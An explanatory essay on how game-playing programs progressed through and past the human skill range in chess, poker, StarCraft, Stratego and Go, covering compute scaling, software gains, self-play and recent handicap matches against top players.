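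Chess programs seem to have improved faster before the 1980s than afterwards. According to a post by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, their ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years from the 1980s. Programs gained about 66 points a year between 1957 and 1968, 48 a year from then until 1983, when Belle reached 2250, and 28 a year from 1983 to 2006. These rates are rough because the ratings come from different pools, but they suggest that the upper part of the range took longer than the table implies. At the average pace for 1957 to 2006, programs would have needed 15 years to get from Belle's level to the 2006 level, but they took 23.

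Even nine years is much longer than Alexander's single day, so the calculation doesn't support the prediction of an overnight crossing, at least for chess. It does show why people who agree on the facts can describe them so differently.

### From professionals to champions in other games

People have mostly tested game programs against experts, so the programs' progress through the upper part of the human skill range is much better documented than their progress through the lower part. *Progress in artificial intelligence*, an online reference page, dates machine victory over the champions to 1997 in Othello, 2006 in Scrabble and 2017 in shogi.

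| Game | First professional-level result | First win over the best | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | early 1990s: TD-Gammon played close to the best people | 1979: BKG 9.8 beat the world champion Luigi Villa 7–1, with lucky dice | players changed some standard openings to match the programs |
| Othello | 1980: The Moor won one game of six against the world champion | 1997: Logistello beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 | programs stayed ahead |
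| Scrabble | 1998: Maven beat the champion Adam Logan 9–5 | 2006: Quackle beat the former world champion David Boys 3–2 | luck with the tiles still lets people win games |
| Shogi | 2013: Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, an active professional | 2017: Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, holder of a leading title, 2–0 | AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Elmo, the same year |
| Poker, two players, no betting limit | 2015: Claudico finished in a statistical tie with professionals | 2017: Libratus beat four professionals | 2019: Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables |
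| StarCraft II | 2018: AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each | no formal match win over the very best | the project ended in 2019 |
| Stratego | 2022: DeepNash reached the top three on an online site | 2025: a much cheaper program overtook the best people | training costs fell to a few thousand dollars |

In backgammon, a program beat a top player before programs played as well as top players, because of the dice. Villa made the better moves in 1979 and still lost. Short matches are weak evidence of skill in games with this much luck, and that includes Quackle's 3–2 win when taken on its own.

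In the other games, the time machines took to go from professional level to champion level tended to get shorter over time. It was nine years in chess (1988 to 1997), four in shogi, about two in no-limit poker and five months in Go. Better methods and larger budgets probably explain some of this. But the intervals also depend on when somebody arranged a match, and companies that want to beat a champion arrange matches quickly.

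### Poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, but if a program always made the same move with the same hand, its opponents could use its moves to guess its cards. The best programs therefore learn how often to make each move with a given hand.

The usual method is *counterfactual regret minimisation*. If a program folds and wins nothing when calling would have won 30 chips and raising 10, its "regret" is 30 for calling and 10 for raising. It adds these to a running total for that situation, and the next time it has a 75% chance of calling and a 25% chance of raising. Over a very large number of practice hands, its average behaviour in a two-player game approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

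In 2007 the University of Alberta's Polaris used this method to play limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes. It narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six, becoming the first program to beat a group of professionals by a statistically convincing margin. By 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, was practically unbeatable at two-player limit hold'em. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts at least 14 years from the first serious attempt, Michael Caro's ORAC, to Loki, a better-than-average program from 1997, and another 18 from Loki to Cepheus. ORAC reportedly beat professionals in private in 1983 but mostly lost at the World Series of Poker the next year, and nobody properly documented its level.

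No-limit poker is harder because players can bet any amount. In 2015 Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes bet amounts like $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Its successor Libratus, which recalculated its strategy more precisely as each hand neared its end, won by a large margin in 2017. With six players, an unbeatable strategy is no longer guaranteed, but Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, still won decisively. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and varied its play.

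### Programs that stopped near the top

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden. AlphaStar learned first from human games and then from games against copies of itself. On 12 December 2018 it beat the professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0, though he was not playing his usual side. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score.

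Many players thought AlphaStar had won by being faster. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compares its actions per minute with those of human professionals. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 and MaNa 270. But MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where every action counted. Professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and AlphaStar needed a five-second burst at almost 500 in each of its wins over MaNa. It also received a list of the units in play instead of watching a screen, and in those games it could see the whole map at once.

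In January 2019 DeepMind tried a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. It had trained for only half as long, and MaNa beat it by repeatedly exploiting an obvious mistake in how it handled its units. That summer a later version played anonymously online and reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That put it among about the top 135 players.

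DeepMind published the result in October 2019 and moved on, so AlphaStar finished just below the best human players. Nothing in its record suggests it had reached a limit. It was also hard to decide what would count as winning. Simple programs had long controlled dozens of units separately in ways no person can, though they still couldn't win matches against strong players. A StarCraft program can become stronger just by acting faster, so whether it is superhuman depends on the speed the organisers allow.

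Stratego shows that a program may stop near the human level only because work on it ended. Each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players online, but it was not clearly better than the best of them, and DeepMind did not take it further. In 2025 researchers led by Samuel Sokota reported a program that was far stronger than the best human players and cost a few thousand dollars to train. If nobody had returned to the game, DeepNash might have looked like evidence that machines have trouble getting past the best humans.

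### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander accepted that Grace had the better data, but he still found Yudkowsky's picture of the scale hard to give up, and he tried several ways of reconciling the two. Grace's point about mutations didn't satisfy him, because he still wondered why the gap between a mouse and an average person wasn't vastly greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

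He also suggested that human brains are badly suited to chess. If a $5,000 gaming computer could run only *Minecraft*, its user could still build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it would manage only a couple of operations a second. Weak chess players may be using their brains about as inefficiently, while masters have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power. People would then differ enormously at chess and much less at things brains evolved to do, such as seeing.

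The ImageNet result fits this theory, since even the worst of the five untrained people got 74% right and programs crossed the human range in a few years. But it is a single case, and the short human training may explain it just as well. Alexander himself thought driving counted against the theory. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet in 2017 he believed driverless cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

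He also suggested that machines are rarely at human level in any simple sense. They may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. AlphaStar, for example, controlled battles better than any person could but kept making mistakes that no professional would repeat. Alexander was surprised that the average should land in the human range so often. A reader called alexsloat offered a sensible answer on Slate Star Codex. He said that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, which is why there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

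Alexander thought the best explanation was that the human range really is wide. He invented a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50. It would spend most of that time within the human range, as chess programs did.

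Nobody has a real scale of this kind. Alexander looked at the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger by subtraction (5 points, against 2). The dispute about distances can't be settled until somebody says which kind of distance matters for building machines. Yudkowsky proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to make the debate more precise with curves showing how much improvement a given investment brings. Each side could then state which possible explanations of those curves it thought the historical record had ruled out.

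A wide human range isn't entirely reassuring, either. Alexander reasoned that if evolution got from chimpanzees to people so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

### General-purpose systems

Yudkowsky's line was about whole minds, and a program that can only play chess has no obvious place on it. AI models that handle many kinds of question are a closer test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) put people and models on one scale, using their scores on technical and scientific tests. It placed average people at 0.55, specialists with doctorate-level knowledge at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53.

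By the lab's trend line, the best models passed average people in December 2022 and specialists in May 2025, taking 29 months to cross half of the range from average people to top performers. The other half is the same size, so if the trend stays linear, models would reach the top performers after another 29 months, in October 2027.

Most of the human groups have only two to four scores, and the researchers had to leave out eight of their 38 tests because people find them easy and models have found them hard. With those eight tests included, average people scored higher than specialists, mainly because few specialists had taken them. The lab also warns that a model that matches specialists on closed questions may still be unable to do their jobs.

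If the scale is roughly right, general models are crossing the human range in about five years, at least on technical questions. That is much faster than chess or Go programs did, but much slower than the overnight jump. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, but added that machines had still spent less than 7% of AI's 75-year history crossing it, which is also about five years.

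The forecast date of October 2027 may already be too late. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, teams of specialists and exceptional students together solved 35% in four and a half hours. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% by September.

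## Why did improvement not stop at the human level?

Chess programs kept improving past the human level because of faster computers, better software, training that rewarded winning, and the practical advantages of being a program. These had little to do with how well people played. In the early 2000s, when programs were drawing matches with world champions, some people expected the balance to last. Jeff Atwood's 2006 post *Chess* quotes a writer who thought that grandmasters were improving as fast as computers and might even pull ahead again. That would have required something to hold the programs back at about the level of the best people.

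### A controlled test of computing power

Hardware and software improved together over the history of chess and Go, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) kept the method fixed and changed only the amount of computation. It used AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides.

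Hex suits such an experiment because the board can be any size. A program called MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed reference point that chess and Go ratings lack. Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure every network's distance from it.

The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. For each board, he then plotted the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training. The curves start flat at the level of random play, rise in a nearly straight line and flatten out at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted line is

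rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. On a 9×9 board the line reaches zero, or perfect play, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A network with a tenth of that training is 510 points short. Each extra row and column multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Doubling a player's computation adds about 150 Elo points. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games, though under the Elo formula a 150-point lead corresponds to closer to 70%. He compares this to a toy contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time.

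Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea. But it rose smoothly, and no feature of the curves marks the level of a good human player. He cautions that this might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. But Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), these patterns are regular enough for developers to work out the best network size for their budget before they start training.

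Computation used for search during play also adds strength, and Jones found that training and search can substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until there was no search left to cut. This surprised him because he had expected search to take much less computation than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice of move in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

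### Rating points per doubling in chess and Go

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each one used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For 104 results from Go programs since 1990, the gain was 246 points, or about 74 per doubling.

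At that rate, the 682 points between the lowest professional level in chess (2200) and Magnus Carlsen's record (2882) take about 9.3 doublings, or roughly 650 times as much computing power. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 2.15 years, so the climb should have taken 20 years. It took about 23, from Belle in 1983 to Rybka in 2006. A close match is expected, because Thompson and colleagues fitted their line to much the same history. Extending the line for another 9.3 doublings gives a rating of about 3564. Stockfish 13 had reached 3547 by July 2021, only 15 years after Rybka.

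Differences in computing power statistically account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. Hardware did not necessarily cause 88% of the progress in chess, because better software arrived in the same years as faster computers, and a line fitted to computing power also picks up the effect of software. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation, noting that engineers have tested the effect directly and that owners kept paying for more expensive machines. Deep Blue's team, for example, planned on a gain of 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling.

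An experiment with a single program avoids the problem. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, played Stockfish 8 against copies of itself that had half as much time, then halved the time again and again. Read from the bottom up, the results show what each doubling added:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 2439 | – |
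| 34,000 | 2716 | 277 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 86 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 175 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 53 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 67 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 108 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 28 |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 20 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 |

The table runs from slow to fast, so each gain is over the row above. Ten doublings added 863 points, an average of 86 each, not far from the historical 73. But the first five added 658 and the last five only 205. The individual gains are unreliable because some of these matches had only 100 games, too few to tell a gain of 14 points from no gain. Games between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate rating gaps.

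Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 falls between the third and fourth rows. The gains shrink over the whole range, starting well below that rating. They don't drop sharply near it, as they should if human level were a barrier, and the doubling that carried Stockfish past it produced one of the larger gains. The decline also depends on the engine. In a similar test of Houdini 3, a doubling still added 70 points until the program was searching about 4 million positions a move.

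Experts disagreed about how far search alone could go. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* recalls two forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner's group, which built HiTech, concluded from games between versions of its program that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought predicted that a search of 14 or 15 half-moves, with extensions for critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's strength fell between these forecasts. It beat Kasparov in 1997, but Regan estimates its rating from the quality of its moves that year at about 2850.

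### Better software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected evidence on how fast software improves in chess and Go, logic problems, physics simulations, factoring, optimisation and machine learning. It found that better algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year over three. In both games, roughly half of the gain seemed to come from hardware.

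Grace mostly got these shares by estimating how much progress faster hardware should have added and subtracting that from the total, and she calls the chess estimates very noisy. She also warns that people tend to write about problems where progress has been unusually fast, and that what is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about.

A more direct approach is to run new software on old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with Stockfish 8, released in 2016. ("Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software isn't good enough yet.) Hippke's first answer was a home computer from 1994, but in the 2021 post he used measured speeds for Stockfish on old processors and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own time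 reached that level in about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a good home computer could have played about as well as he did if somebody had known how to program it.

The opposite experiment runs old software on a new computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment. He suspected that some apparent software progress was really adaptation to newer computers, because programmers design each engine for the computers of its day.

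*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good home computers became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. But Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, so the software improvements were equivalent to five doublings of computing speed, while hardware provided three.

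Eight times the computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. Hippke divided this by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, and concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and software the rest. However, both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the software improvement. Adding the 189 points to each gap, rather than counting them as part of it, lowers hardware's share to 23–33%. All the test games were played at 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in slower games.

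Hippke also tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first attempt, so the gap could not be measured. Rebel then drew 18 and won none of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, which puts it about 940 rating points behind when both ran on the same machine. By Hippke's estimate, a computer 200 times as fast had added only 274 points to Rebel's rating, or 23% of the total gain over 25 years. This estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from two different lists.

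Software's share of the improvement also depends on the level of play. Christiano looked at what it would take to win the 1995 computer championship. Modern software would have cut the computation needed about fiftyfold, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of computation more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems more important. At the 2015 level of play, however, software seems far more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any computer. Extra computing power helps little if a program can't use it well. Regan describes a test in which a current engine on a phone easily beat a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times as fast.

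### Why winning is a better target than copying

A program trained to copy human moves scores best when it gives each move the probability that people will play it. If 30% of strong players make a certain mistake, the program should give that mistake a 30% probability. Favoring a better move that nobody plays would lower its score.

A program trained to win has no limit short of perfect play, because any change that wins more games counts as an improvement, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A program that already beats its opponent 999 times in 1,000 learns little from another win, but however strong it gets, it wins and loses about equally often against its own latest version. It can therefore keep learning even when, like a human champion, it has nobody stronger to play.

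The clearest evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, which overtook a network that DeepMind had trained on human games, even though that network still predicted professionals' moves better. Predicting human moves and playing well were therefore different skills. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training target, because self-play also supplied millions of new games, while the number of human games was fixed.

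A program that starts from human knowledge can still surpass human play if its developers use results to guide later changes. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol started from human games, and Stockfish relied on handwritten formulas until 2020. But Stockfish's developers kept a change only if it helped the program win more games, so they could discard any human idea that turned out to be wrong.

### Programs that outplayed the people they copied

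Copying can still produce a player somewhat better than its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose archive for the period held about a billion games. The networks learned to predict what came next in each game, given as a string of text, without ever receiving the rules or seeing a board. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500.

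After 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, the first two networks both had ratings of about 1500. The network trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower was therefore playing far better than any of those players. The third network did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

The explanation resembles a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six mistakes. A network that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays the best move every time, even though most of the players got it wrong. Programmers can make a network favour its most likely moves more strongly by lowering a setting called *temperature*. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network that only copies the frequencies can never beat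 its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results.

The networks surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperature. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its chance of winning rose by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player and so are rarely the network's most likely move.

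A vote can't correct a mistake that is also the most common choice. If 50% of players fall for a trap and 40% avoid it, the low-temperature network makes the mistake every time. This may be why the third network failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. They found that stronger players' choices were less varied, though they could check this only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

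The study covered only three networks and levels up to about 1500, so it doesn't show how much a program would gain by copying grandmasters. If the explanation is right, the gain would be smaller than the 1000-rated network's, because grandmasters make fewer careless errors to remove. Zhang and colleagues also say that the effect is not evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert could not. Such a vote would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37, which commentators at first took for a mistake.

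### The advantages of being a program

A program's skill is stored in a file that can be copied, whereas a chess master's skill took years of study to acquire and cannot be transferred to another person. Volunteers around the world can run the same version of Stockfish on the same day, and DeepMind could have AlphaGo Zero play well over a thousand games at once. Copying is so easy that it has caused disputes. In 2021 Stockfish's developers complained that ChessBase was selling a program, Fat Fritz 2, that was a recent version of Stockfish with minor changes.

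Programs also don't tire or get nervous. Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move in his 2006 match, which no serious engine would do. Regan estimated players' ratings in famous matches from the accuracy of their moves alone. By this measure, Kasparov played at about 2585 in the 1997 match, well below his peak rating of 2851. The margin of error is 260 points either way, and accurate moves are harder to find against a strong opponent, so this is only weak evidence that the pressure of the match affected him.

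Programs probably passed the human level mainly because their improvements accumulate. A new version starts with everything the old version could do, so even tiny improvements add up. A hundred changes like the Stockfish adjustment of May 2025, which gained 1.18 rating points, could add over 100 points if their effects were independent. Each new human champion, by contrast, has to learn chess from the beginning. Books and coaches help, but the highest human rating rose by only 31 points from Kasparov's peak to Carlsen's.

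Rebel is a longer-running example of this. Version 6 was rated 2415 on the Swedish list in 1996, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives version 16.2 a rating of 3544, a gain of 1,129 points in about 27 years. The original author, Ed Schröder, was still working on it. Faster hardware and a switch to neural networks account for much of the gain, but he didn't have to start again to use them.

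Programmers can build on each other's work too. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, said it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from Stockfish and another open-source engine, Ippolit. Grace looked in the ratings for a burst of progress caused by open-source engines and didn't find one, though her data ended in 2013, the year Stockfish's volunteer testing began.

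### Was there a slowdown at professional level?

None of these causes depends on how well people play, so there is no obvious reason for them to stop working at the human level. Progress could still slow there for indirect reasons. Developers might run out of human games to learn from, sponsors might leave once a machine has beaten the champion, or programmers might lose interest.

Chess programs' ratings show no lasting slowdown. The top program on the Swedish list gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, according to Grace. Programs passed the best human rating in 2006, and from then to 2020 the top program on the list gained 656 points, or about 47 a year. The list covers ordinary computers, which started well below special machines like Belle, so they had further to climb. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also describes fairly regular progress since 1951.

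However, Grace found almost no progress at the top of the lists for about five years after a large jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 came out. A loss of interest would have shown up at roughly this time, but some of the lists changed their hardware or methods in those years, which makes the pause hard to interpret. It also didn't last. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish gained 379 points on equal hardware, or about 47 a year from software alone, compared with the roughly 25 a year from software that Grace's estimates imply for the decades before. The two figures come from different lists, but there is no sign in them that programmers had run out of ideas after their programs surpassed people.

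Funding changed when machines reached the human level. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. In Go it peaked in 2008, when MoGo's programmers used a supercomputer, and again when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Companies evidently pay the most for a win over a champion. Chess programs kept improving after the cuts because computing kept getting cheaper and better software needed less of it, so volunteers with ordinary computers could soon do more than IBM had. In Go, David Wu trained KataGo on at most 28 GPUs two years after DeepMind had turned to other work.

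StarCraft and Stratego are the two games in which programs stayed near the top of the human range because a project ended. In Stratego this lasted only about three years, until another team took up the game at low cost. A sponsor's departure can delay progress at the human level, but the delay is likely to be short if the next team can afford to continue and still has rivals to beat. Chess engine developers met both conditions, since they could enter their programs in tournaments against each other long after the last serious match against a person.

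Running out of human data would be a more lasting problem, because no amount of money can buy games played above the best human level. Chess and Go programs avoided it by producing their own training data, which they could do because the rules determine who won. The network that copied players rated up to 1500 had only human games to learn from, and it stopped at about those players' level. More games from the same players would probably not have improved it much.

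## How far ahead are the best game programs now, and is there a ceiling?

People would lose nearly every game against the best chess engines on equal terms, so such games no longer show how far ahead the engines are. Handicap games still do. Volunteers run versions of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, that start without a knight, a rook, a queen or some combination of pieces. By December 2025, these versions had played over a million games on the chess site Lichess.

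### Chess with pieces missing

An ordinary engine is bad at giving odds. It evaluates each move as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it starts without a rook, every move is losing and it has little basis for choosing the ones most likely to cause trouble. Leela's odds versions use networks trained for handicap games and a search that favours complicated positions. They also avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than being outnumbered 5 to 4.

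Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers and helps tune them, so he isn't a neutral observer, but anyone can look up the games.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, has tried three of the handicaps. In May 2025 he played 16 games at knight odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. He won the first, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. Kaufman pointed out in a forum thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), that this was much better than the results of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win.

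Nakamura expected a rook to make more of a difference. In the rook-odds match a few weeks later he won two games, drew five and lost seven, even though he also moved first in eight of the 14. He had earlier drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has less than three minutes.

| Handicap | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 14–2 |
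| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44½–14½ |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |
| Queen | under 3 min | Nakamura | level |

By the Elo formula, Leela performed 338 points above Nakamura when it played without a knight and 130 points above him when it played without a rook. The 338 figure may be a little high, because Nakamura was talking to viewers while he played and resigned some games early. Leela had a faster graphics card for the rook match, but Kaufman thinks this helped only slightly. Since February 2025, Leela has won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against top-50 grandmasters, probably including its games against Nakamura.

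Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge that produced Xiong's result. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table before Xiong, an American grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were only one piece ahead.

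In blitz, then, nearly all of the best players need a handicap larger than a rook, and a queen for a knight is about right for some of them. Kaufman is fairly sure that the knight-odds version would win every game without a handicap against any person, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. One draw in 5,000 games would imply a lead of about 1,600 Elo points, but checking this would take more games than anyone is going to play.

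### More time on the clock

People do much better with more time to think. On 29 November 2025, 19 players rated from 1900 to 2463 played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Most of them received rook odds, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on one home computer.

Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, which gave Leela a performance rating of 2321, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Even with an extra rook, people had to play very accurately to win. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some who lost scored 90 to 92%.

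Against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela's performance at the same odds was 2909, almost 600 points higher than at classical speed. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at classical speed than in blitz, so the Leela Chess Zero project suggests that odds games widen the difference. The extra points may instead come from the strength of the opponents. Leela plays as if its opponent is strong enough to make the odds fair, so it readily allows early draws by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones turn down. Its performance therefore tends to rise with the strength of the opposition. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it was 2417, which cuts the difference from blitz to 492 points.

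The same analysis estimates that at classical speed Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds, and with one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The knight estimate is weaker because it is based on only two games in Jerusalem, both of which Leela won, one of them against the player rated 2463, and on extrapolation from faster games. If it is right, the world's best players, rated around 2800, should beat Leela at knight odds in classical chess. The same players lose heavily at knight odds in blitz, so the handicap needed for an even match depends on the time control.

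### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The handicap in Go is smaller than the ratings suggest. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Before the third game, KataGo's evaluation put him 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

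| Game | Result | Points Shin lost from his starting lead |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | all of them |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | about 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | about 7 |

Shin had five hours for each game, plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

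The organisers also reduced some of KataGo's settings for handicap games, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview after the match. Those settings come from training that KataGo's author, lightvector, describes in *KataGo new run*. KataGo plays games against itself in which one side searches more deeply but starts at a disadvantage. The network's input includes which side it is playing, and it learns that aggressive moves work well for the side with the deeper search. Without this training, KataGo plays a handicap game as if its opponent were as strong as itself, which is roughly the mistake ordinary chess engines make when giving odds.

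KataGo's opening move in the first game was so odd that Morse at first thought the handicap settings were on. Shin seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He thought KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him, so he played too defensively, then attacked too hard to compensate. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) records in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game Shin chose a long opening sequence that he had memorised, partly from studying KataGo's analysis. It filled a whole corner and left less room for complications. He survived a difficult fight in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing. He had an easier time in the third game, where he avoided fighting and gave up a few points to keep the position simple.

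Morse thinks Shin was at least as good as KataGo at working out sequences of moves, but that KataGo was better at judging the positions they led to. A person may see that two lines of play both lead to a win by seven or eight points and still be unable to tell which is safer.

### What three games can and can't show

Some headlines about the match left out the handicap, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, but the headline on the Chinese report begins with the two-stone handicap. Nothing in the match suggests that Shin would win without the handicap.

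Shin's result was still a surprise, because top programs usually beat professionals at two stones. Tencent's program FineArt plays professionals at that handicap on a Go server, with one minute per move. Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of these games, slightly fewer against the very best players and more against ordinary professionals. These games are casual, while Shin's match came with 250 million won in prize money and fees, and a car.

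Three games are too few to show that Shin is much better than FineArt's opponents. If his true chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time. Given sampling error alone, the 2–1 result is compatible with a true chance from about 9% to 99%. Even if the improvement was real, it could have come from Shin's skill, his five hours, KataGo's 20 seconds or its reduced settings. We can't tell from the match how much each contributed.

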